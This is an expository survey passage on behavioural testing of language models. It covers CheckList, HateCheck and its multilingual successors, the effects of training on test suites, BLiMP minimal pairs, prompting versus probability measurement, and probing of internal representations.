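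The last two rows suggest another shortcut. RoBERTa nearly always answered "same" when the two names came in the same order in both questions and "different" when they were swapped. This shortcut should give the right answer for *Is Sean hurting Ethan?* and *Is Ethan hurting Sean?*, which are different questions with the names swapped, but RoBERTa's reported failure rate on such pairs is 100%. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, noticed that the released suite labels these pairs as duplicates, apparently by mistake. If the published failure rate was calculated with those labels, RoBERTa got every pair right.

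### Failures in reading comprehension

For the third task, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger BERT on questions about short passages. On SQuAD, its training dataset, its answers overlapped with the correct ones at an F1 score of 93.2. On the templates, it failed 20.0% of simple comparisons, 60.8% of questions about who did something to whom, and 67.5% of questions about passages with a negation.

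BERT failed every test case in which the negation was in the question. For example, given a passage in which Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, it answered "Mark" to the question of who is not an actor. Guessing between the two names would fail about half the time, so a 100% failure rate points to a systematic error. Here BERT answered as if "not" were absent. Yoon and colleagues later found the same error in many answers from current models.

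BERT's error rate on one template varied widely with the words in its slots. Told that John is not a doctor and Mary is, BERT wrongly named the man as the doctor in 89.1% of cases. With the roles reversed, it wrongly named the woman in 3.2%. For "secretary", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. A single failure rate for negation would average these figures and hide the gender stereotype.

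### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether the method helps people other than its inventors. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment model in the table. The team already had benchmarks, including one for negation. It thought of about 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many faults it had not known about. Some of its ideas were new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation, as in *I wish it was good*.

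The second study was a controlled experiment with 18 people who had experience in natural language processing. Each had two hours to test how well BERT detects duplicate questions. One group of six got no guidance, another got the list of capabilities, and the third got the list and the template tools. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table shows averages per person.

| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
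|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 additional faults. The templates multiplied the examples by forty but added less than one fault per person. With six people in each group, the difference between the last two columns could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, but a person who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. The count treats every failed test as a separate fault, even though several tests can fail for the same reason.

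### HateCheck

In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. To find out what a detector must be able to do, they reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 employees of non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate.

The result was a list of 29 functionalities in 11 classes. The functionalities are narrower than CheckList's capabilities. The class "negation", for example, has one functionality for hateful statements and one for harmless ones. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) reprints the full list with the number of test cases for each functionality, 3,728 in all. Röttger and colleagues wrote some of the cases individually and generated others from templates by filling in each of seven groups: women, trans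 people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Annotators then checked the cases.

Eighteen of the functionalities are forms of hate. The other eleven are harmless texts that resemble hate in their wording:

| Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|
| {Group} are scum. | Statements like "{Group} are scum" are deeply hurtful. |
| {Group} lives do not matter. | No {group} deserves to die. |
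| I hate {group}. | I love {group}. |
| I find all {group} disgusting. | I really can't stand cauliflower. |

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets, and two commercial systems. On held-out tweets, the BERT classifiers had accuracies of 91.5% and 92.9%. Only 5.8% and 5.0% of the tweets were hateful, so a program that never flags anything would have scored higher. HateCheck showed that the classifiers tended to react to particular words, such as slurs and the names of groups, so they flagged many harmless texts, including those in which somebody quotes hate to condemn it.

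HateCheck's overall accuracy can also mislead. According to the counts that Luz de Araujo and Roth reprint, 2,563 of the cases are hateful, so a program that labels every case hateful scores 69% and passes all 18 hateful functionalities. Only the separate results for the 11 non-hateful functionalities show that the program doesn't distinguish hateful text from other text.

### What the tests assume about features

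An invariance test applies counterfactual invariance to a chosen feature and a limited number of texts. The tester must first decide whether the feature is irrelevant, which depends on the task. CheckList uses a change of place name as an invariance test for sentiment. In duplicate detection, the same kind of change is a directional test, because two questions about population are no longer duplicates if "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in only one of them. A failed invariance test shows directly that a model depends on the feature.

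A functionality test on negation checks that a necessary feature, the word "not", does not decide the answer by itself. HateCheck's negation class has 140 hateful cases and 133 harmless ones, so a classifier that uses only the negation is right about half the time. Within this class, the feature nearly meets the condition for a competency problem. CheckList's examples *not poor* and *didn't love* test the same thing, but the tester has to look at both results, because a classifier that treats every negation as negative gets *not poor* wrong and *didn't love* right.

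### Choosing the abilities

Nobody has a complete list of the abilities that a language task requires. CheckList's ten rows include linguistic abilities such as negation and coreference, but also fairness, which is a social requirement, and robustness to typos, which concerns the quality of the input. The Microsoft team added rows of its own, such as sentiment that depends on expectations, as in *There was no air conditioning*, which is a complaint only if the customer expected some.

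HateCheck's interviews make its list less arbitrary, but they also make it specific to English and the seven groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages with 27 functionalities, or 25 for Mandarin. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and words that only look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

The protected groups also differ between countries. Local experts consulted national legislation to choose them for *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), which covers Southeast Asia. People living with HIV are on the lists for the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers are only on Thailand's. To validate the translated templates, three native speakers per language labelled 16,415 cases. The researchers kept 13,579 cases, each with the intended label from all three speakers and no complaint about unnatural wording. They discarded about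 5% because translation errors or cultural mismatches made them nonsensical.

### Reading a failure

A test usually requires more than the ability it is named after. In the last row of the sentiment table, BERT fails 98.4% of negated neutral sentences, but it also fails 94.6% of neutral sentences without a negation, such as *The company is Australian*. SST-2 has no neutral label, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral only if the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds. The high failure rate on negated sentences is therefore almost no evidence about how BERT handles negation.

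Similarly, the coreference tests for reading comprehension require knowledge of names. In one, Victoria and Alex are friends, "her mom is an agent", and the model has to say whose mother that is. The expected answer is Victoria, although Alex can also be a woman's name. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists interactions between capabilities and the effort of designing templates among CheckList's unsolved problems.

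In some directional tests for sentiment, a model passes if adding a word like "really" does not lower its confidence, or if adding a phrase like "a little" does not raise it. Luz de Araujo and Roth object that this confuses confidence with intensity, since a model can be certain that a review is mildly positive. The BERT model they examined had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite, which leaves little room for an increase, so the "a little" tests are almost impossible to fail.

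Templates also make results look more precise than they are. If 500 sentences differ only in their names and nouns, a model is likely to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Several failure rates in CheckList are exactly 0% or 100%. Such a rate is reliable for that template but may not hold for another wording. BERT failed nearly all of the pairs that contrast *eat before 10pm* with *eat after 10pm*, and nearly all of those that contrast life *before becoming an agent* with life *after becoming an agent*. RoBERTa failed 34.4% of the first set and none of the second.

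### Reading a pass

The commercial models in CheckList passed a simple fairness test. They labelled *I am a black woman* and similar sentences neutral, whichever group the sentence named. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model can pass so simple a test and still be unfair. BERT failed because it always labelled the sentence negative when the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian".

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether language models follow their developers' intentions. These tests can detect specific failures and bound how often those failures occur under the tested conditions, but they do not measure behaviour on untested inputs. A template's failure rate also does not estimate how often the fault occurs in use, because nobody has weighted the templates by how often people write such sentences.

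### Training on the tests

A developer who wants to fix a model's failures on negation could train it on the test cases, but the model may then pass because it has learned the templates rather than negation. McCoy and colleagues had already seen mixed results when they added HANS-like pairs to the training set.

Luz de Araujo and Roth studied this question with HateCheck. They trained BERT on part of the suite, usually after ordinary training on tweets, each time leaving out one functionality, one identity group or one whole class of functionalities. Accuracy rose on the omitted functionalities, and rose more on the omitted groups. This is expected, because the templates for an omitted group are the same as for the others, and most functionalities closely resemble another in their class. When an entire class was left out, training on the rest brought no improvement, and scores on ordinary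 tweets fell significantly.

The classifiers also learned an artifact from HateCheck. All 760 of its cases with unusual spelling, such as missing letters or extra spaces, are hateful. One harmless tweet in the ordinary data asked for a scholarship, with a space after nearly every letter. The probability the model gave to the correct label for this tweet fell from 98.5% before training on HateCheck to 1.4% afterwards. The model also learned something useful. For a tweet that calls men disgusting, the probability of "hateful" rose from 21.4% to 98.4%, although men are not among HateCheck's seven groups.

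In their later study, Luz de Araujo and Roth did the same with CheckList's suites for all three tasks. The table gives the results for BERT models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests. Each score is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate and the result on ordinary data, so a model must do well on both to score highly.

| Task | No training on tests | All functionalities in training | Functionality left out | Capability left out | Test type left out |
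|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The second column gives scores on new examples of familiar tests. A developer who held out no functionalities would see only these scores. For reading comprehension, the gain is 22 points, but nearly all of it disappears on an unfamiliar functionality. Sentiment models kept much more of their gain, so the risk of overestimating improvement depends on the task.

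Training on one template in the suite can even hurt a model's performance on a similar one. *Is Natalie dating Sophia?* and *Is Sophia dating Natalie?* are duplicates, but the corresponding questions about Matthew lying to Nicole are not. A model that has seen only one of these templates in training tends to apply that template's label to the other as well.

The damage was much worse without ordinary data in the second stage. A reading comprehension model trained only on the tests in that stage scored almost perfectly on the minimum functionality tests, but its share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of these models had learned to answer with the first word of the passage or a full stop whenever the input looked like an invariance test, and they answered ordinary questions the same way.

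A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests in this stage learned a similar shortcut. It labelled 95% of film review sentences negative, when 47% were, and labelled almost none of the minimum functionality tests negative, when 43% were. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for the time being. Mixing in ordinary data avoids the worst results, but the table shows that it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar abilities.

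Developers of large language models may unintentionally train on the tests. CheckList and HateCheck have been public for more than five years, so training text collected from the web could include many of their cases.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several language models still did badly on parts of HateCheck in 2025, whether or not it was in their training data. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates, in percent, for three models that classified the cases from instructions alone. The rates are averages over prompts with different definitions of hate speech.

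| Functionality | Correct answer | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 93.8 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| Condemning hate without a quotation | Harmless | 80.5 | 42.1 | 68.9 |
| Abuse of an individual, not as a member of a group | Harmless | 62.1 | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 7.8 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Hate with numbers in place of letters | Hateful | 5.9 | 27.0 | 22.2 |

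Llama-3's nine highest error rates are all on harmless texts, so it mainly errs by flagging too much. Mistral errs in both directions and misses 42.5% of the cases that express hate by implication. Two systems with similar overall accuracy could therefore need opposite corrections. A few of these errors may come from the definition in the prompt rather than a lack of ability. For example, *You make me sick* is harmless only if the definition of hate speech requires a protected group.

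Ng and colleagues tested Southeast Asian languages and also found that the models struggled with implicit hate and with texts that oppose hate. Tests based on slang were the hardest. The paper's abstract names Tagalog as the hardest language, but its introduction names Vietnamese. Besides the translated templates, the suite has 19,802 cases written by a language model. They are about 50% longer than the translated ones and more colloquial, but native speakers checked only 400 of them.

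*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studies one of these functionalities, reclaimed slurs, in real posts. HateCheck labels its 81 cases of reclaimed slurs harmless, though a short text by an unknown writer often doesn't show whether the writer belongs to the targeted group. Chance and Chang used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the targeted community labelled each post, and they had to assume that its author was a member too.

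Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four systems built for moderation, such as LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The moderation systems performed about the same as the general-purpose models. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

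The comparison between the two kinds of system is rough. LlamaGuard 3 only labels a text as unsafe and names a category of harm, and Chance and Chang counted every unsafe label as classifying the slur as derogatory. A post may have been labelled unsafe because of something else in it, such as sexual content.

Tests of negation are hard to write. Yoon and colleagues negated existing questions and had people and a language model check a sample. The people and the model both accepted the grammar in 95.8% of the decisions. They both judged that the negation applied to the right part of the question in 77.1%, both judged that it did not in 7.5%, and disagreed on the rest. Some apparent failures on such a benchmark may therefore come from questions that do not mean what their writers intended.

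*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* limits this problem by including prompts without negation, some with the answer "yes" and some with "no", so its main comparison does not depend on whether a model can handle negation. The neutral sentences in CheckList's negation tests lacked this precaution.

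## Minimal pairs: testing grammatical knowledge one phenomenon at a time

BERT failed CheckList's tests on neutral sentences partly because it had been trained on a sentiment dataset without a neutral label. A test of grammar can avoid such side effects because the language model needs no task-specific training. The model already assigns a probability to every sentence, so a tester can compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical. Linguists call these two sentences a minimal pair. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 English minimal pairs, sorted by grammatical phenomenon.

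### Scoring a pair

One of their examples is *The cats annoy Tim* against *The cats annoys Tim*. Most language models predict each word from the words before it, so the probability of a sentence is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

Both sentences start with *The cats*, so only the remaining factors can make a difference. The values below are invented.

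| Factor | *The cats annoy Tim* | *The cats annoys Tim* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verb after *The cats* | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| Probability of *Tim* after the verb | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Product | 0.0000004 | 0.00000004 |

The grammatical sentence is ten times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so the model passes. It would also pass if the ratio were 1.01. The model's score is the percentage of pairs it passes, and guessing yields 50%.

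The probability of a whole sentence also depends on words that have nothing to do with agreement, such as *Tim*. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model could give "is" a higher probability than "are" after *The cats* and still rank *The cats are numerous* above *The cats is numerous*, because "numerous" is much more probable after "are". They therefore also compared probabilities only at the critical word. The two methods gave similar averages, but their results for single phenomena sometimes differed. Transformer-XL, a network trained on Wikipedia, did much worse on agreement when whole sentences were compared.

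### Twelve phenomena

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, called paradigms, grouped into 12 phenomena. Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each paradigm, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items with grammatical annotations, such as which kinds of object a verb takes. They chose phenomena that textbooks commonly discuss and that pairs of sentences of equal length can illustrate. The length requirement excludes most forms of ellipsis, for example, because leaving words out makes a sentence shorter.

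To check the pairs, they asked 20 crowd workers to choose the better sentence in five pairs from each paradigm. They dropped two further paradigms because the majority disagreed with the intended answer on more than one of the five pairs. For the remaining paradigms, the majority vote matched the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers matched it 88.6% of the time.

The table gives percent accuracy for eight of the phenomena. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four, using counts from 3.1 billion words of news. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, was trained on 83 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2 was trained on roughly 8 billion words of web text.

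| Phenomenon | Pair | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
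| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| All 12 phenomena | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

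A filler-gap dependency links a word such as "what" to the gap where a phrase is missing, and an island is a construction that blocks this link. Negative polarity items are words such as "ever", which normally need a negation, a question or a word like "only".

GPT-2 was about as accurate as people on agreement but 14 points worse on islands, a difference that its overall score of 81.5% doesn't show. Warstadt and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to the amount of training data, since four sizes of GPT-2 scored almost the same. They estimated that the smaller networks would need well over $10^{20}$ words to match people on islands and negative polarity, based on how slowly those networks improved. Their own results cast doubt on this extrapolation. At the LSTM's rate of 0.36 points per doubling of the data, GPT-2's larger training set should have added about 2.4 points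 on islands, but GPT-2 scored 24 points higher than the LSTM. GPT-2 also has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

### Cues that remain in a pair

A minimal pair is a contrast set in which the edit always changes the label. Any word that stays in both sentences therefore occurs equally often in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, exactly as a competency problem requires. Only the words that differ can predict the label on their own, so a benchmark has to balance those across pairs. For determiners and nouns, BLiMP includes pairs that change the noun (*that chair* / *that chairs*) and pairs that change the determiner (*that chair* / *those chair*). But in two of its negative polarity paradigms, "ever" occurs only in the ungrammatical sentence, so a model that prefers sentences without the word passes even if it has not learned when English allows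 it.

Warstadt and colleagues found a clear case of such a one-sided preference. Four of the filler-gap paradigms compare "that" with a question word. "That" is correct in the two where nothing is missing from the rest of the sentence, and the question word is correct in the two where an object is missing.

| Pair (grammatical version first) | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
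| Danielle finds out that / who many organizations have alarmed Chad | 83 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| The same contrast with a relative clause in between | 81 | 97 | 94 | 92 |
| Nina has learned who / that most men sound like | 18 | 43 | 56 | 77 |
| The same contrast with a relative clause in between | 20 | 14 | 56 | 75 |

A model that always preferred "that" would score 100% on the first two rows and 0% on the others. The LSTM comes close to this pattern when a relative clause intervenes, so its 97% on *finds out that* is no evidence that it has learned how question words and gaps go together. GPT-2's result is only weak evidence.

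Another cue is how likely anyone is to say the sentence. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with the eight strings one can form from *The* or *A*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Three are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. People on Earth talk about one particular moon far more often than about several, so the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* may be more probable than the grammatical *The moons emerge*. These two strings differ in only one word, but they are a poor test of grammar because their intended messages also differ. Comparing *The moons emerge* with *The moons emerges* keeps the intended message fixed.

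BLiMP doesn't always isolate grammatical knowledge. One negative polarity paradigm pairs questions like *Should Monica ever grin?* with ungrammatical statements like *Monica should ever grin*. People chose the question 98% of the time, but the LSTM did so for only 2% of the pairs and the 5-gram model for 1%. Guessing would yield 50%, so something other than grammar must have determined the models' choices on nearly every pair. The likely reason is that statements are much more common than questions in encyclopedia and news text.

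### What word sequences and simple rules can solve

Warstadt and colleagues conclude from the 5-gram model's low score that local word statistics probably can't solve BLiMP, which is true of the benchmark as a whole but not of every paradigm. The 5-gram model scored 100% on pairs like *Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne* against *Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne*, since "that herself" is a rare sequence. It also scored higher than the LSTM on island effects. Agreement across an intervening noun is a more informative test. In *The sisters who met Cheryl bake*, the noun nearest the verb is singular, and the 5-gram model scored far below chance on such sentences. GPT-2 scored above chance on them, though 22 points lower than on sentences without the intervening noun.

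Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, pursued this further with BabyBERTa, a small network meant to resemble a child. BabyBERTa learned from about 5 million words of child-directed speech, and its developers tested it on Zorro, a simpler benchmark in the style of BLiMP. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one on words and one on parts of speech. For each paradigm, they also wrote a simple rule that ignores sentence structure.

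| Benchmark | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, parts of speech | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro (23 paradigms) | 78.9 | 63.4 | 57.6 | 94.0 |
| BLiMP (67 paradigms) | 60.7 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 84.3 |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 Zorro paradigms and on about a third of BLiMP's (21 according to the text, 23 according to the summary table). This is less impressive than it sounds, because BabyBERTa was often near chance on BLiMP and taking the better of two baselines on each paradigm favours the baselines. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also call Zorro the weaker benchmark. One reason they give is that a 5-gram model scored 78.9% on it, but that is BabyBERTa's score. The results of the hand-written rules still support the conclusion that Zorro is weaker.

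Some of these rules make no sense as grammar. Choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" perfectly solves one Zorro paradigm about islands, and choosing the sentence that starts with "only" solves two BLiMP paradigms. The rules scored close to chance, about 50% and 55%, where a noun comes between the subject and the verb. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that the subject is always the first noun even there, so a model could succeed by matching the verb to that noun without analysing the sentence.

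The rules differ from the shortcuts in natural language inference because a language model tested on BLiMP hasn't seen the labels. A network trained on SNLI can learn from thousands of labelled examples that "nobody" indicates contradiction, but the language model has no labels from which to learn to look for "the" in third-last position. It passes by such a rule only if it has already learned from ordinary text a preference that happens to agree with the rule. A preference for common words or sequences could plausibly arise this way, but an odd positional rule is much less likely to. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that models use their rules, but say it is hard to rule out. The 5-gram results are the more serious objection, because they come from a model that learned from text alone.

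Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also object to implausible sentences such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, but implausibility might still interact with the grammatical contrast. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger instead, a set of 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight handmade examples of each and graded ratings from many native speakers.

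On this dataset, a three-word sequence model did about as well as BabyBERTa once its scores had been corrected for sentence length and word frequency. The neural models' scores varied more among sentences of the same type (0.45 to 0.55 standard deviations) than people's ratings did (0.29). Labeling sentences as simply grammatical or ungrammatical can mislead. Linguists labeled *Sarah accurately counted the change* ungrammatical, but people rated it 1.21, almost the same as *Sarah counted the change accurately* at 1.23. By comparison, they rated *Melissa seems that is happy* −1.14.

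Word sequences also account for much of what language models do on ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 training snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. This does not imply that the models lack grammar, because the grammatical continuation in ordinary text is usually also the familiar one. A model that has learned agreement will therefore rarely make different predictions from one that has learned sequences. Test sentences like *The sisters who met Cheryl bake* are useful because they distinguish between the two.

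### Reading probabilities or asking

A tester can also ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call this a metalinguistic judgement, because the model must answer a question about language instead of using it. They compared this method with direct probability measurement on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For grammar, they used 390 pairs from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, a similar collection. In the direct method, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as *Every child has studied* and *Every child have studied*. In the prompts, they asked either whether one of these was a good sentence of English or which of the two was better, and they worded each question in three ways.

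The direct method was nearly always the most accurate, both here and in two further experiments, on word prediction and plausibility. Models that beat chance did better when given both sentences together than when given one at a time. The less a task and its prompt resembled predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the model's probabilities.

Part of the gap between direct measurement and single-sentence judgement comes from the scoring. To get both sentences of a pair right, a model has to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so a tendency to say "yes" lowers its accuracy. Direct measurement only ranks the two sentences, so this tendency can't affect it. The prompts that show both sentences make a fairer comparison, and direct measurement usually scored higher there too. Hu and Levy gave no solved examples in their prompts and tested no chat models, and they name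 both as limitations.

Hu and Levy suggest distinguishing a model's competence, which is the information in its probabilities over sentences, from its performance, which is what it answers when asked. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they quote, rejects any such distinction for language models. He argues that a person can correct a slip with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long it has. Hu and Levy reply that examples in the prompt, or letting the model write out its reasoning, can correct some errors. However, as the example of the moons shows, a model's probabilities over sentences also reflect what people tend to talk about, so they aren't a pure measure of grammatical competence.

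### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, drew a much more negative conclusion by prompting models. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. The sentences covered eight phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times. The first two columns below are their results, and the last two are calculated from them.

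| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

Eighty native speakers, ten for each phenomenon, judged the same sentences. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the models' on grammatical sentences but was far higher on ungrammatical ones. Their answers, unlike the models', also became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned the relevant rules. They argue that people make errors from fatigue or distraction, which do not affect a model, so a model should be at least as consistent as a person.

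The inconsistency that Dentella and colleagues report is weaker evidence than they suggest. They used the default settings, under which a model normally samples its answer from its probabilities. A model with a fixed 0.87 probability of "yes" would then change its answer from one trial to the next about 23% of the time, and they estimate the average rate at 18% to 26%. The low accuracy is harder to explain by random sampling. When they counted only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell further.

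Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. With this method, the models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. One ungrammatical example begins *The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired* and lacks a verb for the athlete, such as "won". People were right on only 47.1% of these sentences. The higher the probability text-davinci-002 assigned to a sentence relative to its counterpart, the more people tended to accept it. The correlation between surprisal (negative log probability) and acceptance was −0.74.

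Hu and colleagues also dispute some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues counted *Gary still perhaps drives to work* as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of this kind. Other "errors" involved "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which many speakers use.

Finally, the models were asked a slightly different question from the people, who had to press one key for correct and another for incorrect. When the models received the people's full instructions, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the human participants by the original labels. The independent paper *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) agrees that the negative results need strong qualification.

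Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that the reanalysis replaced absolute judgements of single sentences with relative judgements of pairs, and added new sentences. They have a point, because a model can rank every pair correctly and still have no threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and Hu and colleagues compared models' rankings with people's absolute judgements. The objection does not affect BLiMP, where people also chose between two sentences, or the result for GPT-4, which judged single sentences under the same instructions as people.

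Dentella and colleagues had anticipated another defence, that the models might not understand the question. They argue that if any test that works for people can be dismissed as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language becomes unfalsifiable. But the claim that a model ranks grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones is falsifiable, and small models fail this test on islands. The evidence from the davinci models is best read as showing that they could not reliably report whether a sentence was grammatical, but that their probabilities were sensitive to most of the violations.

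In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) tested ChatGPT on 148 phenomena with three tasks. ChatGPT rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose between two sentences. The researchers compared its answers separately with linguists' and laypeople's judgements, so disagreeing with a disputed label, like the one for *still perhaps*, would not automatically count as the model's error.

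### Probing internal representations

Holmes, a benchmark that Waldis and colleagues published in 2024, examines the vectors a model computes for a sentence rather than its probabilities or answers. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, on these vectors to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech or which noun a pronoun refers to. The model's parameters stay fixed. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about the property.

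*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses a shorter version, FlashHolmes, which has nearly 200 datasets, some derived from BLiMP, for 66 tasks in morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. It covers more than minimal pairs can, because one can label a discourse relation but can't easily turn it into a pair of sentences, one of them ungrammatical. According to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), Waldis and colleagues compared models of different sizes and architectures and found that morphology scores correlated highly with results on reasoning tasks.

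A successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information. For example, the exclamation marks that Joshi and colleagues added to their data stayed easy to detect even after balancing. Warstadt and colleagues chose minimal pairs partly because a probe is trained on labelled examples, so one can't tell what the model knew from what the probe learned. The probe can also pick up artifacts in its training data, including the positional rules that a language model would have no chance to learn from BLiMP. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

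A probing experiment can test for a particular confound. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether probes for grammaticality really detect how probable a sentence is. It trains one set of probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, with Llama-3.1-8B among the models. A probe that depended on probability should fall to chance accuracy on new sentences, while one that detected grammaticality should lose little or no accuracy. This applies the logic of HANS to a classifier trained on the network's internal representations.

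### Current models and other languages

Scoring minimal pairs requires the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial chat models often withhold. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI removed access to arbitrary word probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Testers of closed models can then use only prompts, which Hu and Levy found less reliable. Open models such as Llama allow all three methods.

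*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) surveys only tests that use prompts, because its focus is the knowledge people can access by talking to a model. It distinguishes between the abilities to use grammar, analyse it and explain it to learners. A model could therefore do well on BLiMP but analyse grammar poorly, as many native speakers would.

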